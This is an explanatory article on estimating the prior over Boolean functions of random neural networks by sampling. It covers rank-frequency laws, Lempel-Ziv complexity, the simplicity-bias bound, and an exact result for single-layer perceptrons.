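# Sampling random neural networks to estimate their prior over Boolean functions

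## Networks, Boolean functions and the prior over functions

An artificial neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants, and training is the search for good values of those constants. Before training, the constants are usually set at random, but the network already computes a function. If the inputs are short strings of bits and the output is a single bit, running the network on every possible input identifies exactly which function it computes. A new set of random constants may produce a different function. After many repetitions, the share of networks that computed a given function estimates that function's probability before training. This probability distribution is the network's prior over functions.

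Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, ran this procedure on a small network and found that a few simple functions appeared vastly more often than the rest. Earlier research on Bayesian neural networks, which attach a probability distribution to the constants, had already connected random networks with distributions over functions, as *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) recounts in its short history of the subject.

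### Boolean functions and truth tables

A Boolean function takes a string of n bits and returns one bit. For n = 2, the possible inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The function's outputs, listed in numerical order of the inputs, form a string of four bits called its truth table. OR, which returns 1 if at least one input bit is 1, has the truth table 0111. AND, which returns 1 only if both bits are 1, has the truth table 0001. XOR ("exclusive or"), which returns 1 if exactly one bit is 1, has the truth table 0110.

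A truth table for n bits has 2^n positions, and each can independently hold a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n bits. That makes 16 functions for n = 2, 256 for n = 3 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5. Valle Pérez and colleagues chose n = 7, which gives 128 possible inputs and 2^128 functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and much of the later work kept that size.

### From weights to a function

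A fully connected network passes its input through successive layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds a constant, the threshold term. (Most papers call this constant the "bias", which can be confused with bias in the sense of a preference.) Every neuron except the last then applies a fixed nonlinear function, called an activation function. The two that matter most for the Boolean experiments are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, and tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Without a nonlinear step, the network could only compute a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, however many layers it had.

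The last layer is a single neuron, and a cut-off turns its number into a bit. In the notation of Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, lightly adapted, a network with L hidden layers works as follows:

- h₁(x) = W₀x + b₀
- hₗ₊₁(x) = Wₗ σ(hₗ(x)) + bₗ, for l = 1, …, L
- f(x) = 1 if the final number hₗ₊₁(x), at l = L, is greater than 0, and f(x) = 0 otherwise

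The W's are tables of weights, the b's are lists of threshold terms, and σ is the activation function. A network with no hidden layers is a perceptron, which has one weighted sum, one threshold term and one cut-off. The network that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each, and one output. It had 1,920 weights and 81 threshold terms, one for each hidden neuron and one for the output.

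Let θ denote all the weights and threshold terms. The parameter-function map takes θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with those values. "Function" here means only the truth table, so two networks that give the same 128 answers count as the same function, even if the final number is barely above zero in one and far above it in the other. A great many settings of θ therefore lead to each function the network can produce. For instance, doubling the weights and the threshold term of the last neuron changes no answer.

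Now let p(θ) be the distribution from which the experimenter draws the constants. The prior probability of a function f is

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ,

where the bracket counts as 1 if the network with constants θ computes f, and as 0 if it does not. In words, P(f) is the share of parameter space that leads to f, with each region weighted by how often the random draw lands there. To estimate it, one draws N networks, counts how many of them compute f, and divides by N. The prior therefore belongs to an architecture together with a distribution over its constants, and changing either can change P(f).

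### A prior worked out by hand

For a perceptron with two inputs and no threshold term, the whole prior fits in a small table. The perceptron returns 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than 0. Suppose the two weights are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, symmetric about zero, such as a normal distribution with mean zero. Each weight is then as likely to be positive as negative, and ties never happen.

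The weighted sum is 0 on input 00, w₂ on 01, w₁ on 10, and w₁ + w₂ on 11. The answer to 00 is therefore always 0, because zero is not above the cut-off. The signs of the two weights determine the answers to 01 and 10, and also the answer to 11 if the signs match. If they differ, the sign of the weight with the larger absolute value determines the answer to 11.

| Signs of the weights | Larger in size | Truth table | Function | Probability |
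|---|---|---|---|---|
| both negative | either | 0000 | constant 0 | 1/4 |
| both positive | either | 0111 | OR | 1/4 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative | w₁ | 0011 | x₁ | 1/8 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative | w₂ | 0010 | x₁ and not x₂ | 1/8 |
| w₁ negative, w₂ positive | w₂ | 0101 | x₂ | 1/8 |
| w₁ negative, w₂ positive | w₁ | 0100 | x₂ and not x₁ | 1/8 |

Each of the four sign patterns has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. When the weights have the same sign, their sizes don't affect the function, so the constant 0 and OR each have probability 1/4. When the signs differ, the function depends on which weight is larger in absolute value. Either is equally likely to be larger because both are drawn from the same distribution, so the other four functions each have probability 1/8. For normally distributed weights, a plot of w₁ against w₂ shows the same result. Every direction from the origin is equally likely,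 and the plane divides into six wedges, one for each function. The wedges for the constant 0 and OR span 90 degrees each, and the other four span 45 degrees each.

The remaining ten functions have probability 0. Eight of them return 1 on the input 00, which this perceptron cannot do. The other two are AND and XOR. AND would need two weights that are each zero or below but whose sum is positive, and XOR would need two positive weights whose sum is not positive.

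These probabilities depend on how the weights are distributed and how the bits are coded. If w₁ came from a wider distribution than w₂, each weight would still be equally likely to be positive or negative, so the constant 0 and OR would still have probability 1/4 each, but x₁ would become more likely and "x₁ and not x₂" less likely. The coding of the bits matters even more. If they are written as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the weight with the larger absolute value determines the output for all four inputs. The perceptron then computes x₁, x₂ or the negation of one of them, each with probability 1/4, and never the constant 0 or OR.

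A perceptron with a threshold term can compute AND, but no perceptron can compute XOR. Mingard and colleagues proved in the 2019 paper that one hidden layer of 2^(n−1) ReLU neurons, with threshold terms, can express every Boolean function of n bits. This takes two hidden neurons for n = 2 and 64 for n = 7. Such a network can therefore express even a function with a low P(f), but randomly drawn constants seldom produce it.

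### Entropy and sensitivity

Claiming that a prior favours simple functions requires a measure of simplicity. Many of the experiments use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is lower for truth tables that compress better. Two cruder measures are easier to compute and reason about.

The entropy of a function depends only on the fraction p of inputs that it maps to 1:

H(f) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

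Entropy is 0 for a function that gives the same output for every input and reaches its maximum of 1 for a function that outputs 1 on exactly half the inputs. OR on two bits outputs 1 on three of its four inputs, so its entropy is about 0.81. Valle Pérez and colleagues call entropy "a fundamental, though weak, measure of complexity". It is weak because even a very regular function can have maximum entropy, such as the function that copies the last input bit, whose truth table is 010101…

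The sensitivity of a Boolean function is the fraction of single-bit flips, over every input and every bit position, that change its output. (Some authors don't divide by n, the number of input bits, which makes the figure n times larger.) On seven bits, the function that copies the last bit has a sensitivity of 1/7, because only one of the seven possible flips changes the bit it copies. Parity, which returns 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd, has a sensitivity of 1 because every flip changes its output. The two functions therefore differ widely in sensitivity, even though both have an entropy of 1. Sensitivity is also an imperfect measure of simplicity, because parity has the highest possible sensitivity but can be described in one short sentence.

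### The null hypothesis

Without further information, one might guess that a random network is equally likely to compute each function, an assumption the 2019 paper on entropy calls the naive null model. For n = 7, this model gives each function a probability of 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39.

Under this guess, a network's function is drawn uniformly at random, like a string of 128 coin flips. About 96 per cent of such strings have between 53 and 75 ones, which puts their entropy above 0.97, and their sensitivity is close to one half. In a sample of ten billion networks, the size of the largest run in the 2018 paper, the chance of any function appearing twice would be about 1.5 × 10^−19, so a single repeat would be strong evidence against the null hypothesis.

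The two-input perceptron already violates the null hypothesis of a uniform prior, which would give each of the 16 functions a probability of 1/16. Part of the departure arises because the perceptron cannot express ten of the functions, but its prior is also non-uniform over the remaining six, where a uniform prior would give each 1/6. Some networks can satisfy the null hypothesis. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, identifies an extreme case in which infinitely deep tanh networks with large enough random weights have a uniform prior.

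A learner with a uniform prior over functions cannot generalize. Suppose it is given the correct outputs for 64 of the 128 inputs and picks at random among the functions that agree with them. There are 2^64 such functions, and exactly half of them output 1 on any given input outside the training data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees et al., 2025) includes this learner as a baseline, and it did no better than chance on the unseen inputs.

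Practical networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable constants than training examples, and an enormous number of functions would fit their training data perfectly. The prior may indicate which of those functions training is most likely to produce. However, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) found that how closely the results of training match those of random sampling seems to depend on the amount of data.

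### Why Boolean functions

Researchers study networks that compute functions of seven bits because their prior over functions can be measured, not because such networks are used in practice. The set of functions is finite, and running a network on all 128 possible inputs shows exactly which function it computes. An image classifier can't be run on every possible image, and two classifiers that agree on a million images may disagree on the next.

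Boolean functions can also be written as strings, using their truth tables, so any complexity measure designed for strings can be applied to them. The string depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function, but Valle Pérez and colleagues judged the effect on Lempel-Ziv complexity negligible for numerical order. Experimenters can make the training problem harder or easier by choosing a more or less complex target function. In the 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues compare the role of this system to that of the Ising model, a simple grid of interacting spins that physicists use to study magnetism.

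The choice of seven input bits is a compromise. Estimating the prior by counting requires a space small enough for some functions to recur in a feasible sample. Seven bits give 2^128 possible functions, far more than anyone could sample. Under the null hypothesis of a uniform prior, even ten billion networks would each produce a different function. Counting works at this size only because the prior is far from uniform.

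## Counting functions in millions of random samples

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew new random values for all 2,001 of their network's constants in each draw and counted the resulting truth tables. The constants came from a normal distribution or from a uniform one within fixed limits, with several variances. The largest run had ten billion draws, and runs with other distributions had ten million each. Most of the plots of probability against complexity use 100 million draws. The group also checked that the network can express almost every function of seven bits. Otherwise, a function might have been missing from the sample because the network cannot compute it, just as a perceptron cannot compute XOR.

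### The rank law

Functions did repeat, which a uniform prior all but rules out, and they did so very unevenly. Valle Pérez and colleagues sorted them by frequency, gave the most frequent one rank 1, and plotted frequency against rank on logarithmic axes. The points lay close to the line

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128),

where r is the rank and ln 2^128 is about 88.7. Probability is inversely proportional to rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. The formula gives the most common function a probability of 1.1 per cent, the tenth 0.11 per cent and the millionth about one in 90 million.

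The line has no adjustable constants. Probabilities must add up to 1, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N is close to ln N when N is large, so if Zipf's law holds for all 2^128 functions, the factor in front must be about 1/88.7. The formula doesn't depend on the network's width or number of parameters, and the group argued that P(f) should change little as a network grows, once it can express every function.

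The law can't be exactly right, even for the most probable functions. Suppose the weights and threshold term of the output neuron come from distributions symmetric about zero. Reversing all their signs turns a network that computes f into an equally likely network that computes the negation of f. The most probable function therefore ties with its negation, but the formula makes the second function only half as probable as the first. Permuting the seven inputs produces more ties. The true curve therefore falls in steps, and the formula draws a smooth line through them. The difference hardly shows on axes spanning many powers of ten.

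Valle Pérez and colleagues arrived at a range of 39 orders of magnitude by extending the line to the last rank, where it falls to about 3 × 10^−41. Their largest sample covers eight of those orders, because the lowest frequency that ten billion draws can record is 10^−10, and the other 31 are extrapolated.

Part of that range can be established without the extrapolation. The average probability of a function is 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39, so at least one function must have a probability at or below that level. If the most common function has a probability near 1 per cent, the range is at least 36 orders of magnitude, whatever the shape of the curve in between. The extrapolation adds a claim about that shape, for which the sample provides much less evidence.

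### How much of the prior a sample covers

If the fitted law holds, a function of rank r should appear N/(88.7r) times in N draws. The function at rank N/88.7 is therefore expected once, and adding up the probabilities to that rank gives the share of the prior that the sample covers reasonably well.

| Draws | Rank expected once | Probability held by all ranks up to there |
|---|---|---|
| 10^7 | 113,000 | 14% |
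| 10^8 | 1.1 million | 16% |
| 10^10 | 113 million | 22% |
| 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 50% |

Ten times as many draws increase coverage of the prior by less than three percentage points. Covering half of the prior would take about 10^21 draws, a hundred billion times as many as in the largest run.

The remaining probability shows up in the data as functions that appear exactly once. The law predicts about 84 million of them in 10^8 draws. Counting gives each an estimated probability of 10^−8, the lowest value the sample allows, which is far too high for nearly all of them. The law also predicts that half of them have a true probability below about 4 × 10^−25. The error shrinks quickly as the count rises. On average, counting overestimates the probability of a function seen twice by a factor of two, and that of a function seen eleven times by about 10 per cent.

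Valle Pérez and colleagues knew of this problem. They plotted samples of 10^6, 10^7 and 10^8 draws together, and the sample's size determined the frequency of the rarest functions in each one. They therefore removed the functions seen only once from their main plot of probability against complexity. Under the law, about 1.1 million functions remain after this removal and account for about a sixth of the draws.

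The height of the fitted line gives some information about the unseen functions. If Zipf's law stopped after M functions, the factor in front would be 1/ln M, so a line at 1/88.7 suggests an M near 2^128. This estimate is loose, because an error of 10 per cent in the height would change M by a factor of about 7,000. The height also depends on the total probability of the unseen functions, but hardly at all on how that probability is divided among them. The plot would look almost the same if the law failed just past the end of the sample and all the remaining functions were equally probable.

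### Lempel-Ziv complexity

The rank plot shows that the prior is far from uniform, but not which functions it favours. To find out, the group scored each truth table for simplicity. The ideal score is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the table, but no general method can compute it, so they used a substitute based on a compression scheme that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976.

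The scheme cuts a string into pieces called words. *Beyond Typical Strings* (Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) describes each word as the longest match with the text so far, extended by one new symbol. A copy may overlap its source. A repetitive string needs fewer words than an irregular one because its matches are longer.

Writing M for the length of the table (128 here) and N_w for the number of words, the complexity is

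- K(f) = log₂ M, if the table is all 0s or all 1s
- K(f) = log₂ M × [N_w(forwards) + N_w(backwards)] / 2, for every other table

The factor log₂ M, which is 7 here, is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one word. The other two features come from *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018), which averages the forward and backward counts because this produces more distinct values.

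The special value for constant tables corrects a quirk of the rule. In a table of 128 zeros, the first word is the single symbol 0. The second word copies from the first position and overlaps itself all the way to the end. That makes two words in either direction and a complexity of 14. But "print 128 zeros" requires only the number 128, which takes about 7 bits, so Dingle and colleagues set the value at log₂ M. The all-zeros table therefore has a complexity of 7. (Erturk and colleagues leave out the correction, so constant strings score twice as much in their paper.)

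The alternating table 0101…01 belongs to the function that copies the last input bit. The table's first word is 0, its second is 1, and its third copies from the beginning of the string and runs to the end. The reversed table also takes three words, so K = 7 × 3 = 21. This is a low score for a function with the maximum entropy of 1.

The two directions can give different word counts. The AND of all seven bits returns 1 only for the last input, so its table is 127 zeros followed by a 1. Read forwards, the table has two words: a 0, then a run of copied zeros ending in the 1. Read backwards, it has three: the 1, a single 0 and the remaining zeros. The average is 2.5 words, so K = 17.5.

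### The exponential relation

Plotted against this score, the frequencies had a clear upper edge. Every function with a high probability had a low LZ complexity, and the highest probability at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew the edge as

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on the function. (Some papers write the second constant with a minus sign.)

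The form of this bound comes from algorithmic information theory, which studies the lengths of programs. Dingle and colleagues consider any procedure that turns random inputs into outputs. Here it turns random constants into truth tables. Someone who knows the procedure could in principle run it on every input, list the probability of each output, and give shorter code words to the more probable outputs. An output x would then need about −log₂ P(x) bits. The shortest possible description of x, whose length is K(x), cannot be longer than that, apart from a constant, and rearranging gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + constant). The procedure itself must have a short description, because the description of x has to include it. Dingle and colleagues then replaced the uncomputable K with a computable score and let a and b absorb the unknown constants.

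This argument does not prove that a bias exists, because it only limits how probable a complex output can be, and a uniform prior also satisfies that limit. Dingle and colleagues estimate a by dividing log₂ of the number of possible outputs by the highest complexity. With b = 0, the bound for the most complex functions of seven bits is then 2^−128, which is the probability that a uniform prior gives to every function. A network with no preference among functions would therefore satisfy the bound everywhere. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that these arguments "do not prove that maps are biased" and only describe the form a bias would take. The evidence that this network is biased comes from counting the functions in the random samples.

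A map can also be biased without favouring simplicity. Dingle and colleagues filled a 32-by-32 matrix with random entries of +1 and −1, multiplied it by random strings of 32 bits, and used a cut-off to turn each resulting number into a bit. Over half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs, but an output's probability did not correlate with its complexity. The set-up resembles a layer of a neural network, except that the weights stay fixed while the inputs are drawn at random. The matrix's 1,024 random entries are therefore part of the map, which has no short description. In the Boolean experiment, the weights are drawn at random, and the fixed part is an architecture and an ordered list of 128 inputs, which a few lines of code can specify.

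Even so, meeting the conditions does not guarantee the result. Besides a simple procedure, Dingle and colleagues require many more inputs than outputs, many outputs, a nonlinear map, and outputs that are not mostly pseudorandom (simple to generate but random-looking, like the digits of π). Valle Pérez and colleagues call the last condition the least understood, and their only evidence for it is that they saw no function with both high probability and high complexity. The theory also controls its constants only for very long strings, and 128 bits may not be long enough. Which systems show simplicity bias "has yet to be determined", according to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, a later paper in the same line of work.

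Because the bound has no matching lower limit, a function can be simple and still improbable. A complex function with a probability of one in a million would have appeared about 100 times in 10^8 draws, so the absence of such functions from the plot is solid evidence that there are none. But a simple function with a probability of 10^−12 would most likely not have appeared. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that probable functions are simple than that simple functions are probable. There is some theoretical reason to think that functions far below the bound matter little in total. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) shows that outputs farther below the bound come from simpler sets of inputs, which limits their combined probability because simple inputs are rare.

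The rank law and the exponential relation are closely connected. As Mingard and colleagues note in their 2025 paper, the number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If simpler functions come first in the ranking, a function of complexity K has about 2^K functions ahead of it. Its rank is then about 2^K, and a probability proportional to 1/r becomes one proportional to 2^−K. (The growing number of functions then cancels their falling probability, so each level of complexity receives a similar total.)

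The 2^K growth is a theorem about ideal compression, so Erturk and colleagues checked whether it also holds for the LZ score. They used a sampling method that steps down through ever simpler sets of strings, because uniform random strings are almost never simple. For lengths from 64 to 640, the number of strings at each complexity K grew roughly as 2^K over much of the range and peaked where K was near the string's length. A typical random 128-bit table would therefore score around 128.

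### Input order and other measures of complexity

The functions that copy a single input bit show how much the order of the inputs can affect LZ complexity. A fully connected network whose first-layer weights all come from the same distribution treats its seven inputs alike, so all seven of these functions have exactly the same prior probability. But copying the first or last bit takes three words in each direction and scores 21, whereas copying any of the five bits in between takes four and scores 28.

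If a is close to 1, those 7 units change the bound by a factor of about 100. That is a large discrepancy for two functions of equal probability, but small compared with the dozens of orders of magnitude over which the bound varies. An arbitrary shuffle of the inputs could change the bound far more by turning 0101…01 into a string that looks random. But specifying such a shuffle can take up to about 716 bits, several times the length of the table. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore claim only that order hardly matters among orderings that are simple to describe.

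More seriously, LZ complexity only detects repetition. Parity can be described in one sentence, but its table, which begins 01101001, needs 13 words whether read forward or backward. Its score of 91 is much closer to that of a typical random table than to those of the functions that copy one bit. Other strings with short programs can reach the maximum LZ complexity. A high score can therefore mean either that a function is complex or that it is regular in a way this compression scheme misses.

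The score is also coarse. Erturk and colleagues flipped single bits in strings of length 200. With every level of complexity weighted equally, one flip changed the score by 7.8 on average, about as much as one word adds. Small horizontal differences between points on a plot of probability against complexity therefore mean little.

To see whether the pattern depended on the choice of score, Valle Pérez and colleagues repeated the plot with entropy and three other measures:

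- Boolean expression complexity is the number of operations in a formula for the function. They shortened the formula with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, which looks for a small set of AND terms joined by OR.
- Generalisation complexity is the sensitivity plus the corresponding fraction for flips of two bits at once.
- The critical sample ratio is the fraction of inputs for which at least one single-bit flip changes the output.

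The most frequent functions ranked among the simplest on all the complexity measures. The measures correlated with one another across the sampled functions, but direct calculation shows that they can disagree sharply about individual functions.

| Function of seven bits | LZ complexity | Entropy | Generalisation complexity | Critical sample ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
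| AND of all bits | 17.5 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| copy of the last bit | 21 | 1 | 0.43 | 1 |
| copy of the fourth bit | 28 | 1 | 0.43 | 1 |
| parity | 91 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The critical sample ratio gives parity the same score as copying one bit, because for both functions every input has at least one flip that changes the answer. Generalisation complexity gives parity the same score as an average random function, whose output changes for about half of the single flips and half of the double flips. The Boolean expression measure gives parity the maximum complexity, because writing it as AND terms joined by OR takes 64 terms of seven bits each, and no function of seven bits needs more.

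These measures are far from independent, so their agreement is only partly reassuring. Nearly constant functions score low on all of them, so a prior that favoured only low-entropy truth tables, those with mostly 0s or mostly 1s, would produce similar plots. Valle Pérez and colleagues partly addressed this by training a smaller network on target functions whose entropy was exactly 1. Its error on the whole input space still tended to increase with the target's LZ complexity. This suggests a preference beyond low entropy, but the experiment tested trained networks and did not measure the prior directly.

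There is also a philosophical objection to reading much into the word "simplicity". In a critical discussion of this research, *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every predictor has a simplicity bias under some measure of description length. Given any prior P, one could define the complexity of f as −log₂ P(f), and the exponential relation would hold automatically. The sampling result is not trivial in this way, because Lempel and Ziv devised their measure decades earlier and for another purpose. Still, the finding is only about simplicity as LZ and a few related scores define it.

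### Other weight distributions and later repeats

Changing the distribution of the constants barely affected the rank curve. Valle Pérez and colleagues also plotted probability against LZ complexity for two normal distributions, one with a variance of 2.5 and the other with a variance that shrinks as a layer receives more inputs. Both plots, each based on ten million draws, showed the same kind of bias. These tests all used ReLU networks with independently drawn constants, so they show robustness only for networks of that kind. Two further tests in the same paper, one with different numbers of layers and one with a convolutional network labelling images, also showed a bias towards simple functions.

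In the 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues repeated the seven-bit count with 10^8 draws from much deeper networks, with ten layers of 40 neurons. They compared ReLU and tanh networks with the same Zipf line. The ReLU prior again barely changed with the weight scale. The tanh prior did change, and it resembled the ReLU prior at the smallest scale in that comparison. The result therefore does not depend on having two hidden layers, but the repeat comes from the same research group, since Valle Pérez and Louis co-wrote both papers.

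Other researchers have adopted the method, but there seems to be no published replication from outside the original group, and no correction, from 2025 or 2026. *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (2026) uses LZ complexity to measure simplicity bias in models that combine neural networks with quantum circuits, and notes that this first requires a way to associate a string with each model. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* applies the bound to biology and lists deep neural networks among the systems known to exhibit the bias. Neither paper includes a new count of Boolean functions.

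## What can be proved for a single-layer perceptron

Counting gives estimates, and only for functions common enough to recur. For a perceptron with no threshold term, Mingard and colleagues found one feature of the prior that needs no sampling. It is t, the number of inputs that the perceptron maps to 1. In their 2019 paper they proved that every possible value of t is equally likely, for any number n of input bits:

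P(t) = 2^(−n) for t = 0, 1, 2, …, 2^n − 1.

The value 2^n is missing because the perceptron always returns 0 on the input of all 0s. The two-input perceptron worked out earlier fits the formula, since t = 0, 1, 2 and 3 each have probability 1/4.

The theorem requires inputs written as 0s and 1s and a weight distribution that stays the same when the sign of any one weight is reversed. The distribution must also be continuous enough that exact ties have probability zero. Independent draws from a normal or uniform distribution centred on zero meet these conditions, but the weights don't have to be independent or share a distribution.

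### The proof

One can draw the weights in two steps, first their sizes (absolute values) and then their signs. By the symmetry, each of the 2^n sign patterns has probability 2^(−n), whatever the sizes are. So it is enough to show that, with the sizes fixed, each sign pattern gives a different t.

Call the sizes a₁, …, aₙ, and let N be the set of positions where the weight is negative. For any set S of positions, write a(S) for the sum of the sizes in S, with a(S) = 0 if S is empty. An input x also picks out a set of positions, X, where it has its 1s. Its weighted sum is

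w·x = a(X outside N) − a(X inside N).

Now flip the bits of x at every position in N, and let Y be the set of positions that hold a 1 afterwards. Y consists of the part of X outside N, plus the part of N that X did not contain. Its sum is

a(Y) = a(X outside N) + a(N) − a(X inside N) = a(N) + w·x.

The perceptron therefore returns 1 exactly when a(Y) is greater than a(N). Flipping the same bits in every input only rearranges the inputs, so as x runs through all 2^n inputs, Y runs through all 2^n sets of positions, once each. Hence

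t = the number of sets S with a(S) > a(N).

With probability 1, the 2^n subset sums are all different, because the sizes are continuously distributed. Since t is the number of sums larger than a(N), it is 0 when a(N) is the largest sum, 1 when it is the second largest, and so on up to 2^n − 1 when N is empty and a(N) is the smallest. Each choice of N therefore gives a different t, so for fixed sizes each t has the probability of one sign pattern, which is 2^(−n). This is true for almost every choice of sizes, so it also holds when the sizes are random.

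Here is the ranking for three inputs with weights of size 2, 3 and 4.

| Negative weights | a(N) | t |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 7 |
| w₁ | 2 | 6 |
| w₂ | 3 | 5 |
| w₃ | 4 | 4 |
| w₁, w₂ | 5 | 3 |
| w₁, w₃ | 6 | 2 |
| w₂, w₃ | 7 | 1 |
| all three | 9 | 0 |

If the third size were 6 instead of 4, making only w₃ negative would give t = 3, and making only w₁ and w₂ negative would give t = 4. These two sign patterns would swap values of t, so every t would still occur once.

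This result is closely related to the "typical-value principle", which Hartigan introduced in 1969 and Carlstein describes in *Asymptotic Multivariate Normality for the Subseries Values of a General Statistic*. The principle concerns a statistic computed on various subsamples of the data. For suitable sets of subsamples, the results divide the number line into intervals that are equally likely to contain the unknown parameter. The perceptron's weights can be treated as a sample from a distribution centred on zero. Each nonzero input then corresponds to a subsample of the weights, and the weighted sum has the same sign as that subsample's mean. The 2^n − 1 means divide the number line into 2^n intervals, and because t is uniform, zero is equally likely to fall in each of them. *Sets of Typical Subsamples* (Atkins and Sherman, 1990) gives a group-theoretic condition under which a smaller collection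 of subsamples has the same property.

### From a uniform t to low entropy

A uniform distribution over t is very different from what a uniform prior over functions would produce. Nearly all truth tables on seven bits have between 53 and 75 ones, but this range covers only 23 of the 128 possible values of t, so a random perceptron produces a function in this range 18 per cent of the time. The perceptron's average entropy is about 0.72, compared with nearly 1 under a uniform prior.

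The preference for individual low-entropy functions is stronger still, because all the functions with a given t share a total probability of 2^(−n). Only one function has t = 0. There are n functions with t = 1, because an output of 1 requires a positive weight, and the input whose only 1 is at that weight's position must then be the one input that gives 1. For t = 2, exactly one weight must be positive and exactly one negative weight must be smaller than it in size, which gives n(n − 1) functions. The numbers for seven bits are as follows.

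| t | Functions the perceptron can compute | Average probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/128 |
| 1 | 7 | 1/896 |
| 2 | 42 | 1/5,376 |
| 3 | 126 | 1/16,128 |
| 64 | 1,066,044 | about 1 in 136 million |

If the weights are independent draws from one distribution, the averages for t = 0, 1 and 2 are also the exact probabilities, because permuting the input bits turns any function in the class into any other. Reversing the sign of every weight turns t into 127 − t, so the table's values repeat in reverse order, ending at t = 127. For example, the OR of all seven bits has t = 127 and a probability of 1/128.

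The large number in the last row comes from counting regions in the space of weights. Each nonzero input x divides this space in two along the flat surface where w·x = 0. These surfaces cut the space into regions, and the perceptron computes a single function throughout each region. Mathematicians call the set of surfaces the resonance arrangement, which *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* (2025) defines as having one surface for each nonzero corner of the cube {0,1}^n. *Root Cones and the Resonance Arrangement* (Gutekunst, Mészáros and Petersen, 2019) lists 347,326,352 regions in seven dimensions, so a perceptron with seven inputs and no threshold term can compute exactly that many functions.

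For t = 64, the ranking in the proof shows that the input of all 1s always has the smallest positive sum. That sum can be lowered to zero without changing the output for any other input, so the class contains 1,066,044 functions, one for each region of the same arrangement in six dimensions. The same argument gives 370 functions for n = 5 and t = 16, which matches the number Mingard and colleagues found by drawing ten billion weight vectors.

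The class sizes do not rise steadily towards the middle. On seven bits, the class at t = 64 has less than half the average of 2.7 million functions, though still far more than the classes at the extremes. Random weights produce the constant 0 about 2.7 million times more often than a uniform choice among the 347 million functions the perceptron can compute, so the perceptron's limited range does not explain why the constant 0 is so common.

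These exact counts also make it possible to test the kind of extrapolation used on rank plots of deeper networks. Mingard and colleagues estimated the number of functions by fitting a power law to the perceptron's rank plot and extending it until the probabilities added up to 1. Their estimate was 397 million, about 14 per cent too high. For a perceptron with a threshold term, they got 7.63 billion, about 9 per cent below the true number of 8.38 billion. This accuracy was partly luck, because changing the fitted slope by 0.01 changes such an estimate by a factor of two or three. Both extrapolations were also much shorter than the one to 2^128 functions.

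### A bound on formula length

Low entropy limits how complex a function can be. Suppose f returns 1 on t inputs. One can write f as a list of those inputs, joining the seven conditions for each input with AND and the inputs with OR. Each input takes n − 1 ANDs, and joining them takes t − 1 ORs, so the formula has nt − 1 connectives. If f returns 1 on most inputs, listing the 2^n − t exceptions is shorter. The shortest formula for a non-constant f therefore has at most

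n × min(t, 2^n − t) − 1

connectives. Combining a slightly looser version of this with the uniform distribution of t, Mingard and colleagues showed that the probability of drawing a function that needs k or more connectives is below 1 − k/(n2^n).

The bound shows that random perceptrons produce functions with short formulas far more often than a uniform prior would. On seven bits, a function with t equal to 0, 1, 2, 126 or 127 needs at most 13 connectives, so random perceptrons compute functions that short at least 5/128 of the time, or about 4 per cent. There are fewer than 10^26 formulas with up to 13 ANDs and ORs, and 3.4 × 10^38 Boolean functions, so a uniform prior would produce such a function less than once in a trillion draws. The perceptron's true share is higher than 4 per cent, because the bound leaves out functions with middle values of t that also have short formulas, such as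 the function that copies one bit, which needs no connectives.

This derivation starts from the architecture and the symmetry of the weights, so it proves that a bias exists, which the argument from algorithmic information theory does not. It also holds when there are too many input bits to estimate probabilities by sampling. With 50 input bits, the constant 0 function has a probability of 2^(−50), about one in 10^15, so a sample of ten billion networks would almost certainly not contain it.

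### Preferences among functions with the same t

The theorem gives the total probability of each class but not how that probability is distributed among the functions in the class. To examine this, Mingard and colleagues sampled 10^8 seven-input perceptrons with normally distributed weights and another 10^8 with uniformly distributed weights. After they removed functions that appeared only once, the highest probability at each level of LZ complexity fell as complexity rose, as it had for larger networks. The trend was stronger in a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons.

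They then plotted individual classes of functions with the same t. With normal weights, simpler functions within a class tended to have higher probabilities, and probabilities varied most in classes that contained very regular functions. At t = 64, the seven most frequent functions were the seven that copy one input bit. The class at t = 47 contains no function that simple, and its most frequent function was rarer than the most frequent one at t = 64.

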